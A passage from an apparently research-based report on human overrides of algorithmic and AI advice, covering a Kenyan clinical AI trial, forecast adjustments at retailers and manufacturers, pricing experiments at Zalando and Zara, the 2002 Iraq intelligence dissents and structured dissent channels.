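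A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%), neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. They then judged whether the clinician's response was justified. The breakdown below comes from a flow diagram by Agweyu and colleagues.

| What the clinician did | Warnings | Justified | Not justified |
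|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **284** | **716** |

Clinicians ignored 23.2% of the warnings, rightly or wrongly. The panel judged 71.6% of responses unjustified, but about two-thirds of those came from clinicians who had done part of what the AI suggested.

Following only part of the AI's advice can be reasonable, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. A clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The AI advised reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause of the anaemia, considering further tests and including the anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, but the final notes list no new tests. OpenAI presents this as a success, though a strict reviewer could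 class it as partial adherence.

The panel's verdicts on the clinicians may also largely repeat its verdicts on the advice. Clinicians fully followed safe advice 180 times, and the panel also considered the response justified for 180 fully followed warnings. If these are the same cases, the panel approved of following advice whenever it approved of the advice itself. Because the panel had no separate record of why clinicians overrode warnings, it could also miss good reasons that nobody had written down, such as a patient who refused a test or couldn't afford it.

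Clinicians showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They rejected 40% of the unsafe recommendations (17 of 42) and 22% of the safe ones (206 of 918). Seventeen is a small number, though, and they followed the other 25 unsafe recommendations at least in part.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed by Michigan Public, finds the AI's recommendations seldom wrong but helpful only about half the time. Her best example of a helpful one was a yellow signal, which the left-in-red rate doesn't count. It prompted her to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold, and she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

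### Feedback, compliance and judgement

In the trial, Penda added no incentives to use the AI, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red warnings that the panel reviewed. In the earlier study, visits left in red fell by half once managers coached clinicians and showed them their rates. Recording ignored warnings may change behaviour only when someone shows the record to the clinicians who ignored them. The first month of the earlier study fits this view, since Penda was already logging everything and clinicians still left about as many visits in red as the shadow group.

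The two studies can't establish this, however. The trial doesn't report a left-in-red rate, and the fifth of warnings that clinicians fully followed can't be compared with the fifth of visits left in red. The trial also included some feedback, because Penda's usual audits, peer review and performance reports continued. Many clinicians probably took part in both studies, so some in the trial's comparison group may already have learned from the AI. Notes also improved in the trial without special incentives, so feedback isn't necessary for every benefit. A direct test would give AI Consult to all clinicians and randomly choose which of them see their own rates.

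Rejecting bad advice worsens a clinician's rate, so the measure favors compliance. The AI also decides whether its objection has been met, so a clinician can sometimes clear a warning by writing a fuller note without changing the patient's treatment. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group.

Korom and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they had language models repeat the physicians' reviews. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that the gap may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Clinicians who get used to passing one language model's checks may write notes that another model rates highly.

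Even so, more compliance would probably have helped Penda's patients on average. If clinicians had fully followed all 1,000 warnings in the trial, they would have fully followed 738 more safe recommendations and 33 more unsafe ones. That looks worthwhile unless some of the 33 were very dangerous. The benefit also depends on the AI staying this reliable, because the same rankings would push clinicians to follow its advice even if an update made it worse.

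Penda could keep the incentive and reduce this risk by letting clinicians mark a red warning as wrong and give a short reason. Those visits would not count toward the clinician's rate until a physician had reviewed a sample of them. Reviewers should also check clinicians whose rate is close to zero. About 4% of the red advice in the trial was unsafe, so someone who clears every warning may be following unsafe advice.

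## What do business forecasting, stocking and pricing records show about overrides?

A company that forecasts next month's shampoo sales can check the forecast against actual sales when the month ends, whereas judging whether a Nairobi clinician had handled a warning well took a panel of physicians. Companies also make the same kind of decision thousands of times, and their software often stores both its own recommendation and the number that staff put in its place. Most of this software is simpler than today's AI, but like an AI advisor, it makes recommendations that a person can overrule.

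Sales forecasts largely avoid the problem of selective outcomes. A company sees the month's sales whichever forecast it used, whereas the courts that Angelova and colleagues studied never saw how detained defendants would have behaved on release. The exception is a shop that orders too little, since it can't sell more than it has. Prices are harder to study. A company that cuts a price never sees what the old price would have earned, so pricing studies need experiments or comparison groups.

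### How planners change forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products). For each one they had the software's forecast, the company's final forecast and the actual sales. The software projected past sales forward. Forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff then met to review the results, and could change a forecast to allow for something the software had no data on, such as a promotion.

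The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed about 10%. This took a lot of time. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of staff time (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*).

The table shows the typical error before and after people changed a forecast, as a percentage of actual sales. The averages leave out the most extreme errors.

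| | Average error: software | Average error: after change | Median error: software | Median error: after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers lowered the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer raised the forecast | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer lowered the forecast | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

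Lowering a forecast usually helped. When the manufacturers raised one, their average error got worse but their median error improved slightly, so a minority of very bad increases must have pulled the average up. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. In more than a third of the manufacturers' increases, sales fell below the software's original forecast, so raising it by any amount made it less accurate.

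Overall, the manufacturers' changes cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on increases would have raised this gain to more than 20 points, but that appears to be the gain per lowered forecast. The 3.6 points are averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers changed, and on that basis the gain with a ban would have been about 9 points. A ban would still have helped these companies, but it would also have blocked the increases that were right.

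The retailer's increases look very inaccurate partly because its staff were choosing how much to stock rather than estimating sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to make shops unlikely to run out. That could be a sensible amount to stock, but it is a bad estimate of sales. A disagreement record therefore has to state what the person's number represents. The retailer's software was also poor. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate, on average, than either the software or the staff.

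Large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make a large change only when they have good information, and that many small changes just show that someone has looked at the forecast. They conclude that small changes are mostly a waste of time.

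Blocking people's small changes to forecasts did not help when Fildes and colleagues simulated it on later data. Removing the smallest half of the changes raised the manufacturers' average error from 42.5% to 45.1% where they had increased the forecast, and from 29.8% to 36.0% where they had lowered it. Many of the small decreases had been in the right direction but not large enough. A statistical rule that reweighted people's changes reduced the error on increased forecasts to 32.9%, but ignoring those increases altogether would have produced about the same error (32.3%).

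### Calculating the value of an adjustment

A company can work out what each change added by comparing two errors, a calculation that businesses often call forecast value added:

Value added = |software's forecast − actual sales| − |final forecast − actual sales|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each error counts, not its direction. A positive result means that the person improved the forecast. Dividing by actual sales turns the result into percentage points. (Fildes and colleagues subtract the other way round, so in their paper a negative number is an improvement.)

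Suppose a planner changes the forecasts for three products.

| | Shampoo | Soap | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Planner's forecast | 1,400 | 520 | 120 |
| Actual sales | 1,100 | 480 | 100 |
| Software's error | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Planner's error | 300 | 40 | 20 |
| Value added, in units | −200 | −20 | +80 |
| Value added, in percentage points | −18.2 | −4.2 | +80.0 |

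The planner correctly expected shampoo sales to beat the software's forecast, but raised the forecast by 400 when it needed only 100, which made the error larger. A change in the right direction improves a forecast only if it is less than double the change needed. The planner raised the soap forecast when it should have gone down, and a change in the wrong direction always makes the error larger. The planner changed the soup forecast in the right direction by slightly too little, which still removed most of the error.

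Whether this planner's three changes helped depends on the measure of error. They added 140 units to the total error but reduced the percentage error by an average of 19.2 points, because a small improvement on a product with low sales is a large percentage improvement. This effect may also explain part of the advantage of lowered forecasts in the companies' data. People lower a forecast when they expect low sales, and dividing by low sales makes the software's errors look larger. The advantage is smaller in the median errors, which extreme percentages affect less.

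Neither measure is in money. An extra bottle of shampoo in a warehouse may cost far less than running out of a medicine. A company should weight the errors by what they cost and subtract the cost of the planners' time. It also has to keep the software's original forecast, because the calculation is impossible if the planner's number overwrites it.

### Asking for a reason

A company that wants fewer bad changes to its forecasts could make people explain each change. Goodwin (2000) ran an experiment on this in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*. Earlier research had found that people often change reliable forecasts for no good reason. When a special event does call for a change, they tend to ignore the statistical forecast instead of starting from it. Goodwin tested three simple remedies, which the table illustrates with a forecast of 500.

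| Method | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | The 500 stands unless the person asks to change it | People used the forecasts better and were more accurate |
| Recorded reason | Anyone who changes the 500 has to record why | People used the forecasts better and were more accurate |
| Adjustment only | The person enters "+50" instead of "550" | Less successful |

The first method worked without requiring an explanation, so some of the benefit of having people record a reason may come from the extra effort of making a change rather than from thinking about the reason.

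Hospitals have had less success with requiring reasons for overrides, and doctors have typed meaningless letters into the boxes. One likely cause is that a doctor who sees an alert has already decided what to prescribe and must fill in the box to go ahead. A planner can avoid the box by leaving the forecast alone, so the requirement makes planners more likely to accept the advice.

Making changes harder helps only if the software is usually right. At the retailer in Fildes and colleagues' study, the software's forecasts were poor and lowering them usually helped. Making changes harder there could have discouraged people from making useful corrections.

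There is also little evidence that recording reasons reduces needless changes. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, cites only Goodwin's experiment for this claim and describes its evidence on adjustments as largely from laboratories. In *Against your better judgment?*, Fildes and Goodwin nevertheless advise companies to require written justifications and to check the results of each change.

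Few companies seem to record the reasons for their overrides well. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Three of the four had software with a notes feature, but the forecasters wrote notes so irregularly that they couldn't use them to explain past changes to the researchers. None of the companies reviewed why its changes had gone in the wrong direction.

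People may also change forecasts for reasons they wouldn't want to write down, and *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists several from earlier research. A manager may want to show that they have reviewed the forecast, to look competent, or to satisfy a colleague, and some departments benefit from a forecast that is too high or too low. Looking competent is an especially strong motive where nobody checks whether the changes helped. Calculating value added would expose such changes even if the recorded reasons were dishonest.

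*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another way to address undocumented changes. A language-model agent revises the statistical forecast using a limited set of actions, which it must support with evidence. This could produce a more complete record, but the paper doesn't show whether human planners make better changes when they have to explain them.

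### Ignoring overrides at random

A car-parts retailer tested its buyers' overrides by ignoring some of them. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

A retailer's algorithm recommended that stores stop stocking products that were selling badly. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a randomly chosen group of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The retailer could therefore compare what happened when it followed an override with what happened when it didn't, which isn't possible with an ordinary log.

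The average combined opposite effects for different products. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for new products but reduced it for established and declining ones, which made up most of the retailer's products. A new part has little sales history for an algorithm to use, but buyers can ask suppliers, who know how many parts car dealerships are ordering for warranty repairs.

Suppose new products would bring in 10% of the retailer's profit if it ignored all overrides. A 23% gain on those products and a 5.77% loss overall would mean that overrides cut profit on the other products by about 9%. Accepting overrides only for new products would make total profit 2.3% higher than accepting none. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how a company could miss out on profit by banning all overrides because they do harm on average. The overall figure would also change if the retailer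 sold more new products, even if its buyers' judgement stayed the same.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at the online clothing retailer Zalando, which tried to predict which overrides would be harmful. An algorithm sets each product's price in each country, and category managers can lower it. The managers know about fashion trends that the data may not yet show, but they choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm can choose a different one for each. Zalando scored each override by the expected difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's.

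The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and included only the worst-scoring half of overrides. For 15 days, Zalando blocked a random selection of these overrides without telling the managers. This raised prices by about 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because these products had been making little profit.

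The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked good and bad overrides alike. Among products with an override, blocking it cut revenue by 38% and had no statistically significant effect on profit. But blocking the better-scoring half of overrides reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to raise it, though that increase could be due to chance.

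These results suggest that a company can often tell a good override from a bad one before it sees any sales. It could accept the better ones and ask a second person to review the rest. The score relies on algorithmic forecasts, though, so it may undervalue a manager who has spotted a trend missing from the data. Two weeks is also a short test for clothing, because shops may later have to sell unsold stock at a larger discount. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

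A newer field experiment is also evidence against removing people's discretion entirely, although it took place in a government agency. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026), analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency received lists of cases from either their managers or an algorithm, at random. Using the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Giving analysts a suggested completion date, which the researchers randomised separately, raised that share by about 4 points. The experiment compared managers with an algorithm, so it doesn't show whether managers would have improved the algorithm's lists by overriding them.

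### Showing managers their own results

Zara, a fashion retailer, tried to reduce overrides by changing what managers saw on screen. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines its clearance sales, in which one manager per country sets the discounts each week. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, pricing software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software more widely and expected managers to follow it because their pay depended on revenue. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries.

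The managers didn't have to give reasons for their overrides, but they seem to have kept following their old pricing rule. Before the software, they had usually cut prices when they expected stock to be left over at the end of the sale. The software was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared the overrides with the stock records and found that managers were more likely to override the software the longer a product would take to sell out, by about one percentage point for each extra week.

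In 2011, Zara began to display the measure that the software was designed to maximise, clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect on adherence. In 2012, Zara added the manager's own result for the same week and type of clothing in the previous year. A manager can't tell whether 52 is a good result without a comparison, but a fall from 58 the year before suggests that something has gone wrong.

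After the second change, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the shops. Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because people with unusually high or low results in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

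Zara made both changes for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Managers of Zara's own shops served as the comparison group, but they had helped design the screen and worked at headquarters, so they may have differed from franchise managers in other ways. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study can't show how much of that came from higher adherence. Still, the result suggests that people need something to compare a number with. Penda's clinics compared clinicians with their colleagues, while Zara compared managers with their own past results.

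Zara's managers saw their revenue but not whether their overrides had helped. Legerstee and Franses (2011), of Erasmus University Rotterdam, studied managers who did receive that information in *Do experts’ SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* They followed 21 managers at a pharmaceutical company, each of whom forecast sales in a different country. In the late summer of 2007, the company brought the managers to headquarters, explained how the forecasting software worked, and showed them statistics on how they changed its forecasts and how accurate they had been.

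| | Before (13 months) | After (3 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Average size of change | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Forecasts the managers made worse | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| Managers' extra error compared with the software, as a share of sales | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The managers changed their behaviour, though they still altered more than 98% of forecasts. It is less clear that they became more accurate. Legerstee and Franses call the improvement substantial, but the fall in extra error from 1.8% to 0.2% could easily be chance. Measured in units, the managers went from slightly worse than the software to slightly better, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

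The managers who reduced the size of their changes the most also tended to improve the most. There were only 21 managers, so a few extreme cases could have produced much of this pattern. The study had no comparison group, and the later period covered only October to December, so the season may have affected the results. The study also can't separate the effect of managers seeing their own records from the effect of learning how the software worked.

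Feedback can also fail. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful changes even though the screen showed that the changes were reducing their accuracy and losing them money. People may need help working out which of their changes were bad, which a total score doesn't provide. For example, a planner who learns that her increases for promotions are usually twice as large as they should be can halve them next time.

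### Changing the algorithm instead

Sometimes the better response to overrides is to change the software. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses run by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. According to Sun and colleagues, workers sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, and at other times couldn't or didn't want to follow complicated instructions exactly. For example, the algorithm may calculate that a set of items fits into a small box, but a person may need several attempts to pack them.

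The researchers trained a model on this behaviour to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and the new algorithm changed its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. The time saved is the more convincing result, because an algorithm can reduce overrides by recommending what people would have done anyway.

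Alibaba measured whether the change made packing faster, which is a reason not to treat it as suppression bias, where an AI drops correct advice that people find hard to follow. A box that workers can't pack quickly may be a bad recommendation even if the items fit, whereas a heart-failure drug is still the right treatment when a clinician lacks the confidence to prescribe it.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list several studies in which people overrode an algorithm because it left out some of their costs or incentives, and researchers improved the algorithm after learning why. One is a 2010 study of ordering in retail stores by van Donselaar and colleagues. Suppose a system tells a shop to order everything for Saturday, and the manager keeps moving some of the order to Wednesday, when staff have time to unload it. If the system counts only the cost of holding stock, the manager appears to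 be making a mistake. Adding the cost of unloading would improve the recommendation and remove the need for the override.

Other store managers' overrides seem less informative. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes managers who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushing to place orders it didn't, and attributes this to behavioural biases. An algorithm that copied these managers would repeat their biases. The log would need both the date and the quantity of each order, because a manager who orders the recommended amount a week late has still overridden the advice. A company that can't tell whether its managers' overrides contain useful knowledge could build them into a new version of the algorithm and, as Alibaba did, test it on a random share of orders.

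## Does a formal channel for dissent improve decisions?

A planner who distrusts a sales forecast can replace the number, but an intelligence analyst or AI advisor who distrusts a conclusion can usually only object, because someone else makes the decision. Structured dissent is a formal procedure for stating, recording and answering a disagreement. Such procedures differ mainly in what they require of the decision-maker, as the three levels of prescribing alert do.

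| What the procedure provides | On a prescribing screen | In a government |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the objection | A level 3 alert, which the doctor can ignore | A dissenting note in an intelligence report |
| A duty to answer it | A level 2 alert, which the doctor must give a reason to override | The US State Department's Dissent Channel |
| A power to delay the decision | A level 1 alert, which blocks the order | An official whose signature the decision needs |

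### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action against Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the joint view of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies normally take months to write one. They finished this one in three weeks, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report. The estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found that it had not tried to rebuild the nuclear programme since 1991.

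The nuclear conclusion rested largely on Iraq's attempt to buy 60,000 aluminium tubes, which the agencies learned about in 2001. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for a bomb. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for ordinary rockets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the department's reasons. The tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and their walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium centrifuge rotors. They had the same dimensions as the tubes Iraq had been using for 81-millimetre rockets since at least 1989.

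The State Department's intelligence bureau, the other dissenter, agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes but not about the larger question. The last row of the table comes from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission.

| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and most other agencies | Yes | Yes |
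| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes |
| State Department's bureau | Probably not | The evidence was inadequate |
| Post-war investigators | No evidence of it; rockets were the best explanation | No |

The Energy Department therefore rejected the main evidence but accepted the conclusion because of other signs, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets. The State Department's bureau came closer to the truth but also believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire capabilities related to nuclear weapons.

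### Where the dissent appeared and who read it

The estimate did print the objections. Its opening summary, the "key judgments", gave the Energy Department's view of the tubes in a bracketed sentence and the State Department's view of the nuclear programme in a text box. The State Department also objected to the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but that objection ended up in the section on aluminium tubes by accident, so someone who turned to the passage on uranium would not have found it.

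Few members of Congress read the whole document. Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org cites two counts in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*. In 2004, the Washington Post reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. In 2007, 22 senators told another newspaper that they had read the whole document, though Jackson suspects that number is inflated. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, did read it, found it "pocked with dissent" and voted against the war.

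The State Department's main objection was in the key judgments, where even a hurried reader could find it, so the dissent's failure is hard to blame on poor visibility. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, reports that President Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that described both departments' doubts about the tubes. Jackson also doubts that more senators would have voted no after reading the full report, since most agencies still supported its conclusions.

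The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* describes how the agencies removed caveats from the version they published, which left the public with less information. Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction", making Iraq seem more dangerous.

The objections also arrived late. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA wrote at least nine papers on the tubes, and most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies couldn't read them and object. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the director of central intelligence, who briefed the President six mornings a week, did not know every agency's view of the tubes until September 2002. By then, the President had probably been hearing only one side for more than a year.

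Papers written after the estimate left out the dissent again. In December 2002, CIA analysts reviewed Iraq's official declaration about its weapons and titled the result "U.S. analysis". It went to the President before the State and Energy departments could comment on the draft, and it left out their views on the tubes. A State Department analyst complained by email, but a second paper two weeks later omitted those views too. An Energy Department analyst replied to the complaint, predicting that "the Administration will ultimately look foolish". An AI advisor's objection could easily be lost in the same way if a manager reads only a summary of the case, so the objection should be attached to the recommendation wherever it goes.

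Nobody had a duty to answer the dissenters. The CIA's reply to the rocket theory was that rockets were probably an Iraqi "cover story". *Case Study* criticises this reasoning for turning evidence against the centrifuge theory into evidence for it. The CIA also asked outside contractors to examine the tubes. They got all their material from the CIA, did not discuss it with any other agency, and a day later produced a paper supporting the centrifuge theory. A duty to answer might have required the CIA to explain in writing to the Energy Department why Iraq would build centrifuges from tubes that matched its rockets.

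The estimate's list of dissents was also incomplete. One State Department analyst disagreed with the claim that Iraq was developing drones to spread biological agents, but didn't join the Air Force's footnote against it. The analyst blamed the rush. An Energy Department analyst was content with the estimate because "we got our position in there about the tubes". Recording an objection can satisfy the person who makes it even if the objection doesn't affect the decision.

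### What the dissent was worth to investigators

The record did not change the decision, but it was very useful to the people who later examined it. The Energy Department had dated its papers, so the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could establish that the department had linked the tubes to Iraqi rockets by 9 May 2001, 17 months before the estimate. The committee could also compare each agency's argument with the evidence available at the time. Its staff tried to ignore postwar findings from Iraq until they had finished this comparison, a sensible precaution against hindsight bias.

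The committee sided with the State Department's bureau on the nuclear programme and concluded that the information available before the war pointed to rockets. Without the dissents, it would have been much harder to tell whether the agencies had made an avoidable mistake or Iraq had fooled everyone. The committee did not accept that haste was the main cause. It concluded that more time might have corrected some minor inaccuracies but not the basic flaws.

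One case can't show that dissenters are usually right. Investigators studied this estimate because it was wrong, and dissenting footnotes that turn out to be mistaken don't lead to public inquiries. To find out how much weight dissent deserves, the agencies would have to follow up all of it, including dissent from estimates that proved correct.

### The reforms that followed

In December 2004, Congress passed a law that reorganised the intelligence agencies and required them to make someone responsible for ensuring that analysts considered alternatives. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts should assess plausible alternatives to their main judgement, especially when uncertainty or the stakes are high.

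The Washington Times (2005) reported that the presidential commission recommended formal procedures for analysts to file dissenting views. Analysts would gain the right to put their dissent on record, but agency heads would still decide whether to pass it on. Officials told the newspaper that the agencies had not fully embraced earlier efforts to improve the flow of dissent.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

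The State Department has had a stronger procedure since 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. An employee who disagrees with a policy can send a message to the department's policy planning staff without going through a supervisor. Under the department's rules, the staff should acknowledge it within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules also forbid reprisals, but the channel gives the employee no power to delay the policy.

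In a well-known message in July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The government fell on 15 August. In 2023, a House committee investigating the withdrawal demanded the message, and the State Department let committee members read it after the chairman threatened contempt proceedings. As with the Iraq estimate, the dissent gave investigators a dated record of what officials had been told.

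In 2025, employees sent a message through the channel opposing the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association, credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries and more scrutiny of the decision. But the association supports the people who sent the message, and Congress might have investigated the closure of a whole agency anyway. The message also didn't prevent the closure, and USAID stopped running aid programmes in July 2025.

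The channel still formally exists. A page of the department's manual, updated on 2 January (State Department, 2026), exempts messages sent through it from the department's rules on reviewing employees' statements, so employees don't have to clear a dissent with the people they disagree with. The exemption doesn't show whether employees feel safe using the channel or whether anyone acts on their messages. Outsiders can't calculate a success rate, because most messages stay confidential and the ones they hear about have usually leaked.

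### Do structured techniques help analysts?

Intelligence agencies have also tried to build disagreement into the analysis itself through structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for testing a conclusion. In a "key assumptions check", analysts list the assumptions their conclusion depends on and look for evidence against each one. In "analysis of competing hypotheses", they list every plausible explanation, compare each with all the evidence, and try to eliminate explanations rather than confirm a favourite. If the CIA had applied this second method to the tubes, the match with Iraq's rockets would have counted heavily against the centrifuge explanation.

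The agencies adopted these techniques widely after the Iraq failure, but Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that none of the agencies they looked at routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. They read 63 intelligence publications for this pilot study, which they did for RAND, a research organisation.

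| Publications | Number read | Showed use of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| **Total** | **63** | **18** |

Artner and colleagues thought that the papers that mentioned using techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes. This is weak evidence of better analysis, because the most common technique, writing alternative scenarios, adds outcomes almost by definition, and the researchers did not check whether any of the papers turned out to be right. Some of the other papers may also have used techniques without mentioning them.

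The few experiments have had mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which testing hypotheses in a structured way clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe), but only among people with no professional background in intelligence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate, although the agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures rather than to predict one.

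A later experiment is more discouraging. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 analysts a problem with a known answer. Half had recently been trained in analysis of competing hypotheses and used it, while the others used whatever method they liked. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Correcting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up to 100%, and averaging several analysts' answers, cut the error by 61%. That method requires each person's separate judgement, which is another reason to record judgements before a group agrees on one.

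### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a plan. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which having one did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their existing view.

In most experiments that compare the two, people who sincerely disagree help groups more than devil's advocates do. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers had groups discuss a problem with either a real dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than the others, including groups that knew their devil's advocate believed the argument. This may be because people feel less need to answer someone who is playing a part.

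Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. They asked each person which option they preferred, then formed some groups whose members all agreed and others with one dissenter. Half the groups also used a devil's advocate. The groups then chose what further information to read. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from choosing mainly information that supported their preference.

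Despite these results, devil's advocates can be useful. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. A group with no real dissenter may do well to appoint a devil's advocate, but it should say that the dissent was assigned. Artner and colleagues criticise a CIA paper for presenting two opposing views of a country's future without saying whether analysts really disagreed or had just divided into teams for the exercise.

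The same distinction applies to an AI. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are bad. An AI that objects to 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones will object to 12 bad plans and 8 good ones, so an objection triples the chance that a plan is bad, from 20% to 60%. An AI told to argue against every plan objects to all 100, so its objections don't help identify the bad ones. Its arguments might still be useful, but a disagreement record should label them as assigned. Otherwise, reviewers would count its objections to the 80 good plans as false alarms, even though it was following instructions.

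Language models don't tire of playing devil's advocate, and colleagues can't punish them for it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues randomly assigned groups to one of four versions of such a devil's advocate. It challenged either an AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion, and either did or didn't respond to what people said. The versions that challenged the AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow good advice and reject bad advice. Most versions added little to participants' perceived workload.

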